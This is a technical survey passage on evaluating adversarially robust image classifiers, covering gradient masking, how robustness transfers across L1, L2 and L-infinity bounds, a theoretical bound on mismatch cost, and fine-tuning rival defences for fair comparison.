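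Carlini and colleagues recommend making this comparison image by image, because two attacks can have the same average success rate but break different images. The images to study are those that only the gradient-free attack breaks. For an L-infinity checkpoint tested under L1 or L2, it makes sense to include a decision-based attack, since such attacks exposed masking on MNIST. They are slow, but a hundred images should be enough to reveal masking as severe as it was on MNIST.

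Inspecting the gradients takes less computation. *DRIFT* (2025) compared the gradients of a defended network with slopes measured by moving the input slightly in ten random directions. The two agreed closely, and the gradients were neither vanishing nor exploding. This check rules out zero gradients and many coding errors, but it would not rule out the MNIST problem, where the gradient is accurate but describes a flat region, and the adversarial examples lie well beyond that region.

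### When the attack has to be adaptive

A retuned standard attack that passes these checks is usually enough for a network with ordinary layers and plain adversarial training. Defences that RobustBench excludes for randomness or unusable gradients need an adaptive attack from the start, as does any model with unexplained signs of gradient masking. They still need one when the bound changes, and an adaptive attack from an earlier paper also needs retuning for the new bound.

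Carlini and colleagues describe several ways to begin. With a random defence, the evaluator fixes the random choice and confirms that the attack succeeds, then restores the randomness and averages the gradient over many draws at each step. If a component removes noise and returns nearly the same picture, the attack can run it normally in the forward pass and treat it as if it did nothing when computing gradients. Transferring perturbations from the bare network is also worth trying, since this exposed the neural ODE defence on RobustBench.

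The ensembles of Scionis and colleagues are a poor choice on their own for defences of this kind, because all seven of their attacks need gradients. Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not faithfully evaluate defences with masked gradients or non-differentiable parts. AutoAttack at least includes Square Attack, which does not need gradients. Their framework could accept black-box attacks too, since it needs only a distance for each image.

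Its other main limit is that every score depends on the pool of attacks. The frontier is the best result from seven attacks, and an eighth could lower it. The comparison by area also favours the ensembles over AutoAttack, because they consist of the same attacks that define the frontier. Scionis and colleagues also had to reconstruct AutoAttack's curve by drawing straight lines between ten sizes, which may have slightly worsened its score. Accuracy at the reference sizes is a fairer comparison. On that measure, the 12,000-query ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack on all 13 test models under L2, on 10 under L1 and on only 5 under L-infinity.

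Their suggestion for saving queries has the same dependence. They reject a new defence if its curve after 4,000 queries is already below an established defence's curve after 12,000, because more queries can only lower the new curve further. This is sound as long as the ensemble stays the same, but a stronger attack could lower the established defence's curve by more than the new one's, since the established curve is also an upper estimate.

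### The case for one fixed size

Most papers and leaderboards still report one epsilon, for good reasons. Under the stated-bound rule, one evaluation at the defence's own bound can be enough to contradict its claim. A fixed test without settings also prevents authors from tuning the attack badly, accidentally or deliberately. When Croce and Hein introduced AutoAttack in 2020, they ran it on more than 50 models from 35 papers and found lower robust accuracy than the papers reported in all but two cases. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models. They presented AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, and it still works well as one for L-infinity models tested under L-infinity.

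AutoAttack can also use fewer queries than the largest ensemble, because it skips images that it has already broken. Its average on the test models ranged from 192 to 7,006 queries, compared with a fixed 12,000 for the ensemble. Even with a curve across perturbation sizes, somebody has to decide which sizes matter. An average over the whole curve, such as the Defense Optimality Index that Scionis and colleagues propose for ranking defences, gives weight to sizes that may not matter in any application.

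These arguments are strongest when the fixed size is the training bound. An experiment at another bound doesn't test such a claim, and its epsilon is often just the default from a different dataset or norm. An author should then show the curve and, if both bounds use the same norm, mark them on it. If there is only enough compute for a few sizes, it is better to run a strong attack at the training bound and the attack bound than a weak attack at twenty sizes.

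## How far robustness carries over to other bounds

A CIFAR-10 checkpoint trained for L-infinity 8/255 usually does well at L2 0.5 and badly at L1 12. Scionis and colleagues measured this by running AutoAttack on their models at one standard perturbation size per norm, whatever bound each model was trained for. With 1,000 images per test, a gap of two or three points between models means little. The table names each checkpoint after the first author of the paper or library it comes from.

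| Checkpoint | Trained for | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 0.5 | L1 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang | L-infinity | 67.8% | 71.1% | 11.3% |
| Gowal | L-infinity | 66.5% | 64.2% | 9.1% |
| Chen | L-infinity | 57.9% | 64.9% | 10.7% |
| Rade | L-infinity | 57.6% | 65.7% | 5.3% |
| Engstrom | L-infinity | 51.0% | 59.3% | 4.7% |
| Rade | L2 | 44.1% | 77.1% | 43.1% |
| Engstrom | L2 | 29.6% | 70.3% | 26.2% |
| Jiang | L1 | 35.5% | 62.2% | 52.0% |
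| Maini | L1, L2 and L-infinity | 35.5% | 58.9% | 41.3% |
| Zhong | L0 | 0.0% | 7.4% | 0.2% |

Wang's model scores higher at L2 0.5 than at its own training bound, but L2 0.5 is an easier test. Rade's two checkpoints are both ResNet-18 networks from the same paper, and each beats the other at its own training bound. At L2 0.5, the L2-trained checkpoint scores 77.1% and the other scores 65.7%. At L-infinity 8/255, the L-infinity-trained checkpoint scores 57.6% and the other scores 44.1%.

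Such pairs give a better idea of how much a mismatch lowers robustness. At L2 0.5, Rade's L-infinity model is 11.4 points behind its L2 counterpart, and Engstrom's is 11.0 points behind. At the L-infinity bound, the L2 models trail by 13.5 points for Rade and 21.4 for Engstrom. At L1 12, which neither model in a pair was trained for, the L2 models lead by 37.8 points for Rade and 21.5 for Engstrom.

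The sizes of the bounds are a plausible explanation. An L1 bound of 12 lets an attacker switch twelve colour values from black to white, which has an L2 size of 3.46, about seven times the usual L2 bound of 0.5. Training for L-infinity 8/255 never changes a colour value by more than 8/255 of its range, while training for L2 0.5 at least allows a single value to change by half its range.

Scionis and colleagues tested twelve L-infinity checkpoints on CIFAR-10. One of them, from Stutz, scores 0.0% under all three norms tested, including L-infinity, probably because its method relies on refusing to answer for some inputs and the test ignores refusals. Among the other eleven, accuracy at L-infinity 8/255 correlates at 0.87 with accuracy at L2 0.5 and at 0.03 with accuracy at L1 12. A weak relationship could easily go undetected with only eleven models, but a high place on the L-infinity leaderboard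 is no reason to expect robustness to L1 attacks.

AutoAttack has no L0 version, so for L0 the study reports only the area under each model's robustness curve. It gives this as a percentage of the area for an ideal defence that matches the best model on every image. Zhong's two L0 models score 72.2%, the highest result, and 56.8%. Maini's model (64.6%) and Jiang's L1 model (63.4%) fall between them, although neither was trained on L0 attacks. Robustness therefore seems to carry over much better from L1 to L0 than from L0 to L1, where Zhong's models score 0.2% and 0.0%.

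On ImageNet, two models with nearly the same robustness at the training bound can differ widely in robustness at other bounds. All the models below were trained for L-infinity.

| Checkpoint | L-infinity 4/255 | L2 3.0 | L1 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen | 45.2% | 6.5% | 8.6% |
| Debenedetti | 46.0% | 27.5% | 36.0% |
| Rodríguez-Muñoz | 53.9% | 20.3% | 34.5% |
| Singh (one of three) | 53.8% | 31.6% | 36.1% |
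| Salman (one of two) | 39.1% | 2.2% | 3.0% |

Chen's and Debenedetti's models differ in robust accuracy by 0.8 points at L-infinity 4/255 and by 21 points at L2 3.0. AutoAttack overestimates L2 accuracy on such models, but the gap is almost unchanged under the stronger 12,000-query ensemble, at 4.8% for Chen and 25.6% for Debenedetti. Of the ten ImageNet models, five score below 7% at L2 3.0 and five score above 20%. An L2 attack would look much stronger if tested only on Chen's checkpoint than if tested only on Debenedetti's.

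### Larger perturbations in the training norm

If only epsilon grows, the new bound contains the old one, so robust accuracy cannot rise. *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet* (Singh, Croce and Hein, 2023) measured how quickly it falls for a large ConvNeXt, a convolutional network, trained for an L-infinity bound of 4/255.

| L-infinity size | 0 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 6/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
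| Accuracy | 75.9% | 66.9% | 56.1% | 43.8% | 30.4% |

Each extra 2/255 of perturbation lowers accuracy by a little more than the one before, from 9.0 points at first to 13.4 at the end. Accuracy does not drop suddenly at the training bound, unlike that of the MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues, which fell sharply just above 0.3.

At 8/255, this model even does better than some models trained for 8/255.

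| Model | Trained for | Clean accuracy | Accuracy at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large ConvNeXt | 4/255 | 75.9% | 30.4% |
| Large ConvNeXt, fine-tuned | 4/255, then 8/255 | 71.7% | 33.2% |
| XCiT-L, a vision transformer | 8/255 | 69.2% | 28.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 8/255 | 54.9% | 19.7% |

Fine-tuning for the larger bound raises robust accuracy at 8/255 by 2.8 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4.2 points. The comparison is slightly unfair to fine-tuning, because Singh and colleagues started from a model with 50 epochs of adversarial training, while the unadapted model had 250. The architecture and training recipe probably account for most of the difference between the unadapted ConvNeXt and the ResNet-50, so comparing them doesn't show that training for the smaller bound works better.

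The penalty was larger on CIFAR-10, where Addepalli and colleagues' model trained at 8/255 scored 11 points lower than their 16/255 model when both were tested at 16/255. Testing at twice the training bound is also a bigger change on CIFAR-10, because it means perturbations of 16/255 rather than 8/255.

Dai, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2022) tested a smaller increase in *Formulating Robustness Against Unforeseen Attacks*. They trained three CIFAR-10 architectures for L-infinity 8/255 and attacked them at 12/255. Robust accuracy fell from 47.5% to 28.1% for a ResNet-18, from 49.9% to 28.7% for a WideResNet-28-10 and from 44.4% to 26.1% for a VGG-16, an older convolutional network. All three kept between 58% and 59% of their robust accuracy, a surprisingly uniform result that allows a rough forecast for similar models at this one pair of bounds. An L2 model in the same study fell from 66.7% at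 0.5 to 34.7% at 1.0.

Image resolution complicates comparisons at larger perturbation bounds. Singh and colleagues trained on images of 224 by 224 pixels but found that testing at a higher resolution often improved accuracy. For the large ConvNeXt, accuracy at 320 by 320 was half a point higher than at 224 by 224 under L-infinity 4/255, but 2.5 points lower under 8/255. A resolution chosen for its accuracy at the training bound may therefore be a poor choice when the attack bound is larger.

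### Architecture and training recipe

Architecture is a likely reason the ImageNet models fall into two groups. Singh and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 and a small vision transformer that other researchers had trained for L-infinity robustness with similar recipes. At an L-infinity bound of 4/255, the ResNet had 35.5% accuracy and the transformer 36.6%. The transformer was much more accurate at the other two bounds, with 41.4% against the ResNet's 18.2% at L2 2.0, and 21.8% against 3.9% at L1 75.

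But a small change to a convolutional network can matter nearly as much as switching to a transformer. The standard ConvNeXt begins with a "patch stem", a first layer that cuts the picture into separate 4-by-4-pixel squares and turns each into features. Singh and colleagues replaced it with a convolutional stem, two layers of small overlapping filters, which added about 3% to the network's computation and 0.1% to its parameters. They then improved the training recipe in stages, always training for L-infinity 4/255. Each row below adds to the one above.

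| Recipe | Patch stem: L-infinity | L2 | L1 | Convolutional stem: L-infinity | L2 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random start, basic augmentation | 37.1% | 28.9% | 8.8% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 18.6% |
| Start from a trained ordinary model | 41.6% | 42.4% | 18.9% | 42.2% | 42.4% | 19.7% |
| Heavy data augmentation | 46.5% | 38.1% | 14.9% | 47.5% | 47.8% | 24.6% |
| 300 epochs instead of 50 | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |

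The patch-stem and convolutional-stem versions are never more than a point apart in L-infinity accuracy. The gap in L2 accuracy is initially 11.3 points, disappears when training starts from an ordinary model, and returns with heavy augmentation. That augmentation (random distortions, mixed pictures and erased patches) raised L-infinity accuracy by about five points in both versions, but it lowered L2 accuracy by 4.3 points with the patch stem and raised it by 5.4 points with the convolutional stem. Someone who chose the recipe by L-infinity accuracy alone would miss this difference.

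The details of the stem also affect how well robustness carries over to other norms. In one comparison of small vision transformers, a convolutional stem with early, coarse downsampling had almost the same L-infinity accuracy as the patch stem (39.3% compared with 39.2%) but twice the L1 accuracy (33.2% compared with 16.5%). Singh and colleagues leave open why convolutional stems help so much with norms that training does not include.

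Singh and colleagues measured L2 accuracy with AutoAttack, so their figures may be somewhat too high. On the three Singh checkpoints in the 2026 study, L2 accuracy was three to four points lower under the 12,000-query ensemble than under AutoAttack. An error of that size could not explain a gap of ten points or more unless it affected one stem much more than the other. The same three checkpoints rank near the top of the ten ImageNet models under all four norms, including L0, so their robustness also carries over under attacks that Singh and colleagues did not use.

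Dai and colleagues' results for three CIFAR-10 architectures show that the best model at the training bound can be the worst at other bounds. The last two columns give accuracy when the attacker can choose, for each image, either a change within the training bound or a change of the kind named in the column heading.

| Architecture | L-infinity 8/255 | With L2 1.0 | With spatial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
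| WideResNet-28-10 | 49.9% | 20.9% | 2.3% |
| ResNet-18 | 47.5% | 24.9% | 4.4% |
| VGG-16 | 44.4% | 30.8% | 7.3% |

The order of the three models reverses completely. Three models are too few to establish a general rule, but the reversal makes it risky to use a single "representative" robust checkpoint for an experiment outside the training bound.

### Perturbations that no norm describes

The spatial changes in the last table come from StAdv, an attack that shifts pixels by small distances instead of altering their colours directly. It defeats nearly all the protection that norm-based training provides on CIFAR-10. The corresponding ResNet-18 trained for L2 0.5 kept only 0.8% accuracy once the attacker could also use StAdv. Dai and colleagues also tested Recolor, which changes a picture's colours. When the attacker could also use Recolor, the L-infinity model stayed at 47.5% and the L2 model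 fell only from 66.7% to 66.5%. Failure against one attack without a norm bound therefore does not imply failure against another.

Even on StAdv, results depend on the dataset. On Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet with larger images, the L-infinity ResNet-18 had 34.3% accuracy when the attacker could choose between StAdv and the model's training bound, down from 49.6%. StAdv at its usual strength may be a milder attack on larger images, so this result doesn't necessarily mean that the model learned anything more general.

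Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) ran a more systematic comparison several years earlier in *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types*. They trained ResNet-50 networks on 100 ImageNet classes against five kinds of attack, each at six or seven sizes, and tested every network against all 32 combinations of attack and size. Three of the attacks limited the change in L1, L2 or L-infinity norm. The fourth limited changes to the numbers JPEG uses to store a picture, and the fifth smoothly stretched and squeezed the picture (an elastic deformation).

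Robustness to elastic deformation carried over poorly. Training against the larger deformations generally improved accuracy under those deformations but lowered it under all four other kinds of attack. Because this happened over a range of sizes, Kang and colleagues could rule out an unlucky choice of epsilon as the cause. They also showed that such a choice can easily mislead, using deliberately biased ranges of epsilon that made the L1 and elastic attacks look stronger than in the full results.

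Kang and colleagues found that L2 training gave slightly lower accuracy than L-infinity training under L-infinity attacks and higher accuracy under every other kind. The L2-trained 2026 checkpoints also do better under L1 attacks, but their accuracy under L-infinity attacks is 13 to 21 points lower. A likely reason for the larger loss is the relative size of the training bounds. Kang and colleagues paired an L-infinity bound of 1 with an L2 bound of 300 on the 0 to 255 scale, which is 77% of the largest L2 size that the L-infinity bound permits on their images. On CIFAR-10, the usual L2 bound of 0.5 is only 29% of the largest L2 size within L-infinity 8/255. Whether L2 training carries over better thus depends on the relative size of the bounds compared.

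The attacks in that study aimed for a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than causing just any error, so its accuracies are not comparable with those measured under AutoAttack. The study also used the architecture that did badly under unseen norms in Singh and colleagues' experiments, so its finding about elastic deformation may not hold for newer networks.

### A mathematical limit on the cost of a mismatch

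Can theory say in advance how much a model will lose? Dai and colleagues start from a general definition of a threat model as a rule that assigns to each picture $x$ a set $N(x)$ of versions that the attacker may use. A classifier $f$ then has the adversarial loss

$$L_N(f)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x'\in N(x)}\ell(f(x'),y)\Big].$$

In this framework, the source threat model $S$ is the one used in training, and the target $T$ is the one the attacker uses. A target is "unforeseen" if it contains everything in $S$ and more. Raising epsilon fits this definition, but for a change of norm, the target has to be the union of the old and new bounds, as in the table of the three architectures. The framework therefore does not cover an L-infinity checkpoint attacked only at L2 0.5, where accuracy can be higher than at the training bound.

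During training, a designer can estimate the loss under $S$ on the training pictures, written $\hat L_S(f)$. The loss that matters is $L_T(f)$ on new pictures. The difference between them is the generalisation gap, which has two parts:

$$L_T(f)-\hat L_S(f)=\big[L_T(f)-L_S(f)\big]+\big[L_S(f)-\hat L_S(f)\big].$$

The second bracket measures ordinary overfitting to the training pictures. The first is the cost of the mismatch.

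To limit that cost, Dai and colleagues split the network into a feature extractor $h$ and a final classifier $g$. They define the variation of the features as the largest distance between the features of any two permitted versions of a picture, averaged over pictures:

$$V(h,N)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x_1,x_2\in N(x)}\|h(x_1)-h(x_2)\|_2\Big].$$

Their theorem is

$$L_T(f)-L_S(f)\le\rho\,\sigma\,V(h,T).$$

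Here $\sigma$ limits how much the classifier's output can change per unit of change in the features, and $\rho$ limits how much the loss can change per unit of change in that output. The result holds because, for any picture, the worst version in $T$ and the worst version in $S$ both belong to $T$, so the variation limits how far apart their features can be. The classifier can magnify that distance by a factor of at most $\sigma$, and the loss by a further factor of at most $\rho$.

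The right-hand side still depends on the target, which the designer does not know. Dai and colleagues therefore assume that an expansion function $s$ exists, with $V(h,T)\le s(V(h,S))$ for every feature extractor under consideration and $s(0)=0$. Reducing the variation within the training bound then also lowers the limit on the mismatch. In some cases, no such function exists. For example, if $S$ contains only the unaltered picture, every model has a source variation of zero, even if its features change greatly under attack.

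Dai and colleagues prove that an expansion function exists for norm bounds when the feature extractor is linear and does not stretch some directions vastly more than others. Their formula is loose. When the L-infinity bound of a CIFAR-10 model doubles, the formula multiplies the variation by at least 111, but the variation of a linear extractor exactly doubles, apart from the limits of the pixel range. Whether an expansion function exists for neural networks is an open question. For these, Dai and colleagues instead measured source and target variation on 315 saved versions of ResNet-18 from 15 training runs and drew the lowest straight line from the origin that lay above all the points.

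### Whether the limit predicts anything about a checkpoint

Dai and colleagues calculated a limit on the target loss from those lines and compared it with the measured loss. "Regularised" models are trained with an extra term that lowers their variation.

| Training | Target | Source loss | Calculated limit | Measured target loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 8/255, ordinary | L-infinity 16/255 | 0.93 | 12.85 | 2.44 |
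| L-infinity 8/255, regularised | L-infinity 16/255 | 1.26 | 3.64 | 1.76 |
| L-infinity 8/255, ordinary | Union with L2 0.5 | 0.93 | 7.86 | 0.93 |
| L2 0.5, ordinary | L2 1.0 | 0.64 | 1.91 | 1.93 |
| L2 0.5, regularised | L2 1.0 | 0.85 | 1.16 | 1.51 |

A model that gave each of the ten classes a probability of 10% would have a loss of 2.30, whatever the attack, so a limit of 12.85 is useless as a forecast. The regularised L-infinity model's limit is better, at 3.64, but still higher than the loss from guessing.

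The third row shows a more basic weakness in the limit, which allows the loss to increase by 6.93 even though adding L2 0.5 to the attacker's options did not change the loss. The theorem uses all the variation within the target, including the part already within the source, so the limit stays above the source loss even if the two threat models are identical. An appendix gives a tighter version based on how far, in feature space, points of the target can be from the nearest point of the source. In that version, the allowed increase shrinks to zero when the two threat models are the same.

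In the last two rows, the measured loss is higher than the calculated limit, so some estimate behind the limit must be wrong. The most likely one is the variation, because Dai and colleagues estimate it with PGD, which can miss the two versions that differ most. For the regularised model, the variation would have to be about twice what the fitted line implies for the numbers to be consistent with the theorem.

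The theorem is of little practical use for a released checkpoint, because estimating $V(h,T)$ requires optimising over the target bound, and an evaluator with the access to do that can attack the model under that bound and measure its accuracy directly. The fitted lines might save that work, but they come from ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, and there is no guarantee that another checkpoint lies below them.

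Variation is also a poor way to compare checkpoints. In the main experiments, the "features" are the class scores. Dividing all the scores by five reduces their variation to a fifth without changing any prediction, so robust accuracy stays the same. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds can be loose and may not predict loss under an unforeseen attack well.

### Training for lower variation

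The theorem's more useful product is a training method. Variation regularisation adds the variation within the source bound to the usual adversarial loss:

$$\min_f\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\max_{x'\in S(x_i)}\ell(f(x'),y_i)+\lambda\max_{x',x''\in S(x_i)}\|h(x')-h(x'')\|_2\Big].$$

Training uses PGD to find the two images in the second maximum, updating both at once. A larger $\lambda$ gives the term more weight, and $\lambda=0$ is ordinary adversarial training. The table shows ResNet-18 results on CIFAR-10. In each target column, the attacker may use the training bound as well as the target bound, and "all" adds Recolor to the attacks listed.

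| Trained for | $\lambda$ | Clean | Training bound | L-infinity 12/255 | L2 1.0 | StAdv | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 8/255 | 0 | 82.8% | 47.5% | 28.1% | 24.9% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| L-infinity 8/255 | 0.5 | 72.9% | 48.8% | 33.7% | 24.4% | 18.6% | 12.6% |
| L2 0.5 | 0 | 88.5% | 66.7% | 6.4% | 34.7% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| L2 0.5 | 1 | 85.2% | 67.4% | 13.4% | 40.7% | 34.4% | 11.8% |

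The regulariser helps robustness carry over to larger perturbations in the training norm and to StAdv, without lowering accuracy at the training bound. It does not help the L-infinity model against L2 perturbations of size 1.0. Repeating the training with three random seeds gave the same pattern. The regularised networks are still weak, since an attacker who can use any of the attacks succeeds on nearly nine in ten images.

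The L-infinity model also loses almost ten points of clean accuracy, and a WideResNet loses thirteen. Lower values of $\lambda$ offer a compromise. At 0.3, the L-infinity model averaged 78.9% on clean images and 13.0% against StAdv, compared with 83.0% and 4.2% for ordinary training over the same seeds. Dai and colleagues measured the norm columns with AutoAttack, but StAdv has no comparable standard ensemble. The largest gain, 33.6 points for the L2 model, therefore most needs checking with stronger attacks.

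The regulariser helps less when the training bound is broad. Dai and colleagues added it to a method that limits perturbations by a learned measure of how different two pictures look. With a small limit, accuracy against a choice of L-infinity, L2, StAdv and Recolor attacks rose from 2.1% to 24.9%. With a limit twice as large, it rose only from 27.8% to 28.8%.

### When robustness to one norm rules out another

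*Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* gives an example in which robustness to one bound requires giving up robustness to the other, so no training method could achieve both. In other cases, poor carry-over might only mean that nobody has found the right training method.

The example has two equally common classes, $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. One strong feature, $x_0$, equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. There are also $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $y\eta$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta=\alpha/\sqrt d$ for a positive constant $\alpha$. The sum of the weak features can be a good predictor of the class, even though each one alone is almost useless.

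When $d=10{,}000$ and $\alpha=2$, each weak feature has a mean of $\eta=0.02$ for class $+1$. The sum of the weak features then has a mean of 200 and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right class 97.7% of the time. An L-infinity attack of size 0.04 can move every weak feature's mean from 0.02 to −0.02, which makes the same rule wrong 97.7% of the time. An L1 attack of size 2 can change the sum by only 2, which barely affects the rule's accuracy. However, this L1 attack can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, which the L-infinity attack can't do.

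Combining the features differently does not help. Suppose an L1 attacker flips the strong feature of every input from class $+1$, and an L-infinity attacker raises all the weak features of class $-1$ by $2\eta$. In both cases the strong feature is −1 with probability $p_0$, and the weak features have mean $+\eta$. The two sets of inputs follow the same distribution but have different correct labels, so raising a classifier's accuracy on one set lowers it equally on the other. Every classifier therefore has an error rate of at least 50% when averaged over these two bounds, no better than always giving the same answer.

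The paper proves a similar result for L-infinity changes combined with rotations and translations. The spatial attacker hides the strong feature by moving it among the weak ones. If the feature can move to $N$ positions, the average error is at least 50% minus a term that shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$. Shifts of up to three pixels in each direction give 49 positions.

Pictures are much more complicated than this example, and the paper notes that such simple distributions do not necessarily show that adversarial examples are inevitable in practice. The conflict was milder in its 2019 experiments. On both MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained against several kinds of perturbation usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher than networks trained for each kind separately. The result was much worse on MNIST with L1, L2 and L-infinity together, where accuracy was only 52% under gradient-free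 attacks. But gradient masking made that training less effective, so the figure does not measure the accuracy lost to an unavoidable conflict.

The 2026 measurements rule out a complete conflict between L-infinity and L1 robustness at the usual CIFAR-10 perturbation sizes. If robustness to L-infinity 8/255 and robustness to L1 12 excluded each other as in the example, no model could average more than 10% accuracy over the two, the score of a model that always gives the same answer. Rade's L2 model averages 43.6% and Jiang's L1 model 43.8%. There may still be a partial trade-off, since no checkpoint in the study comes close to the best accuracy under both norms at once.

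Differences in training can also hide or exaggerate such a trade-off. Maini's model was trained for all three norms, but Rade's L2 model beats it at all the standard sizes, with 44.1% against 35.5% at L-infinity, 77.1% against 58.9% at L2 and 43.1% against 41.3% at L1. The two models come from different groups with different recipes, so this comparison doesn't show that training for several norms is pointless. A fair estimate of the trade-off would need the same architecture, data and compute for every combination of training bounds.

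Robustness to two kinds of perturbation separately may also fail to carry over to a mixture of them. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* considers an attacker who splits the allowed perturbation between two kinds. For a linear classifier, mixing two norm-bounded attacks is no stronger than choosing freely between them, and much the same was true of the paper's CIFAR-10 networks. But mixing L-infinity noise with a small rotation or translation was stronger than either attack alone, both in a mathematical example and on trained networks.

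## Comparing defences trained for different bounds

Suppose a group builds a defence against L1 perturbations of size 12 on CIFAR-10 and measures a robust accuracy of 45%. Most of the checkpoints it can download were trained for L-infinity 8/255. Wang's, one of the best at that bound, scores 11.3% at L1 12, so the new defence will look four times as robust in a table with only these two models. Jiang's checkpoint, which was trained for L1, scores 52.0%, 7 points higher than the new defence.

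A problem arises when an author tests a new defence at bound B but compares it with published defences trained for bound A. Four remedies follow, in order of increasing effort.

| Remedy | Extra work | Remaining weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Find a checkpoint trained for B | Attack runs | Architecture, data and recipe may differ |
| Report results at both A and B | Attack runs, perhaps one training run of the new method | Nobody learns how the rival would do if trained for B |
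| Fine-tune the rival for B | One to a few epochs | The rival may be undertrained or substantially changed |
| Retrain the rival for B | A full training run, plus tuning | The rival's recipe may not suit B |

If a released model was trained for a different bound, the author should first look for another checkpoint trained for the bound being evaluated. Even with matching bounds, a comparison would be unfair, for example, between a small network trained on the standard images and a large one that also used millions of synthetic images. The author should also compare clean accuracy, architecture and training data.

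If no suitable checkpoint exists, the author can attack every model at both bounds and list each model's training bound beside its results. Two otherwise similar models, such as Rade's, can each do better at their own training bound, so readers who saw results for only one bound could mistake that advantage for a better method. The comparison improves further if the author also trains the new method for A, because it can then be compared with the rivals at the bound their designers chose.

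### Fine-tuning a rival for the new bound

Fine-tuning continues training a finished network for a short time with a new objective. Croce and Hein (2021) load a robust checkpoint and run adversarial training for the new bound, for three epochs (passes through the training images) on CIFAR-10 or one on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10 they start with a learning rate of 0.05 or 0.01, whichever works better, and divide it by ten for each new epoch. They create the training perturbations with ten steps of AutoAttack's version of PGD. If the original training used extra images, half of every batch comes from a set of 500,000 additional images.

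On ImageNet, the learning rate starts at 0.01 for most networks and drops by a factor of ten after each third of the epoch. The attack takes five steps for L2 and L-infinity and 15 for L1, where the search is harder.

The table gives results for two large CIFAR-10 networks, both originally trained by Gowal and colleagues.

| Original training bound | Fine-tuned for | Clean | L-infinity 8/255 | L2 0.5 | L1 12 |
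|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L-infinity 8/255 | – | 90.7% | 65.6% | 66.9% | 8.1% |
| L-infinity 8/255 | L2 0.5 | 92.8% | 47.4% | 80.0% | 34.0% |
| L-infinity 8/255 | L1 12 | 92.4% | 33.9% | 74.7% | 70.2% |
| L2 0.5 | – | 94.1% | 43.1% | 81.7% | 34.6% |
| L2 0.5 | L-infinity 8/255 | 92.3% | 58.5% | 73.5% | 11.4% |
| L2 0.5 | L1 12 | 92.8% | 29.2% | 75.7% | 68.9% |

Three epochs of L1 fine-tuning raise the L-infinity network's robust accuracy from 8.1% to 70.2% at an L1 radius of 12. The previous best L1 result was 60.3%, although it came from a much smaller network trained without the extra data. Fine-tuning for L2 also works well, giving a robust accuracy 1.7 points below that of the network Gowal and colleagues trained for L2 from the start.

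Fine-tuning works less well from L2 to L-infinity. The L2 network reaches 58.5% at L-infinity 8/255 after fine-tuning, 7.1 points below its L-infinity counterpart. A ResNet-18 trained for L1 shows the same pattern. When fine-tuned for L2, it slightly beats a network trained for L2 (69.8% against 68.7%), but when fine-tuned for L-infinity, it stays below one trained for L-infinity (44.2% against 48.1%). If an author fine-tunes a rival defence for L-infinity and then beats it by five points, the rival's shortened training could account for the whole lead.

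On ImageNet, one epoch of fine-tuning raised the robust accuracy of a small XCiT vision transformer from 2.7% to 33.9% at L1 255, but its clean accuracy fell from 72.8% to 65.8%. An L2-trained ResNet-50 reached 31.5% at L-infinity 4/255. That is higher than one ResNet-50 trained for L-infinity from the start (29.8%) but lower than another (36.7%), so even a matched baseline's robust accuracy depends heavily on its training recipe.

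The saving in compute depends on the network. For a ResNet-18, an epoch of adversarial training takes about 151 seconds on one graphics processor, so three epochs take under eight minutes and the full 80 take 3.4 hours. Most groups can retrain a network of that size. With the extra images, the large network in the table takes over 10,000 seconds per epoch, so three epochs take more than eight hours. Few groups could repeat its whole training. One ImageNet epoch takes about 6 hours for L2 or L-infinity and 20 for L1.

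### When the result is still the same defence

Fine-tuning greatly changes the rival defence. The L-infinity network loses 18 points at its original bound when fine-tuned for L2, and almost 32 when fine-tuned for L1. The two networks in the table start 26.5 points apart at an L1 bound of 12 and end up within 1.3 points of each other. Their final L1 accuracy seems to depend more on their shared architecture and data and the last three epochs of training than on the original training bound.

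Whether a fine-tuned model still represents the original defence depends on what that defence contributed. Fine-tuning with ordinary adversarial training keeps the benefits of a better architecture or a larger training set, but may lose those of a special loss function because it replaces that loss. In that case, fine-tuning should use the original loss and change only the set of permitted perturbations. If the defence is a component that runs during classification, it has to stay in place during fine-tuning, and any setting tuned for the original bound has to be retuned for the new one.

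A useful control is to fine-tune the rival model for its own bound, A, with the same number of epochs and learning rates. If its accuracy at A drops noticeably, the procedure is damaging the model, and the result at B is suspect too. The results table should label the model fine-tuned for B as, for example, "Gowal, fine-tuned for L1 12", because Gowal and colleagues made no claims about that network.

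If the rival beats the new method at B after three epochs of careful fine-tuning, that is evidence against the new method. If the rival loses, the evidence in the new method's favour is weaker, because a longer run or better settings might have closed the gap. The author can test this by adding epochs until the rival stops improving.

When a new defence is claimed to be robust to several norms at once, the fair comparison is with a model fine-tuned for all of them. The relevant measure is union accuracy, the share of images that a model classifies correctly under every listed attack. Croce and Hein compared five ways of fine-tuning a ResNet-18, already trained for L-infinity 8/255, for the union of the three usual CIFAR-10 bounds.

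| Method | What it does in each batch | Seconds per epoch | Average over norms | Union accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | – | – | 38.5% | 7.7% |
| SAT | Attacks in one norm, chosen at random | 161 | 53.0% | 41.0% |
| AVG | Runs all three attacks and adds the losses | 479 | 52.9% | 40.6% |
| MAX | Runs all three and keeps the worst | 466 | 52.8% | 42.2% |
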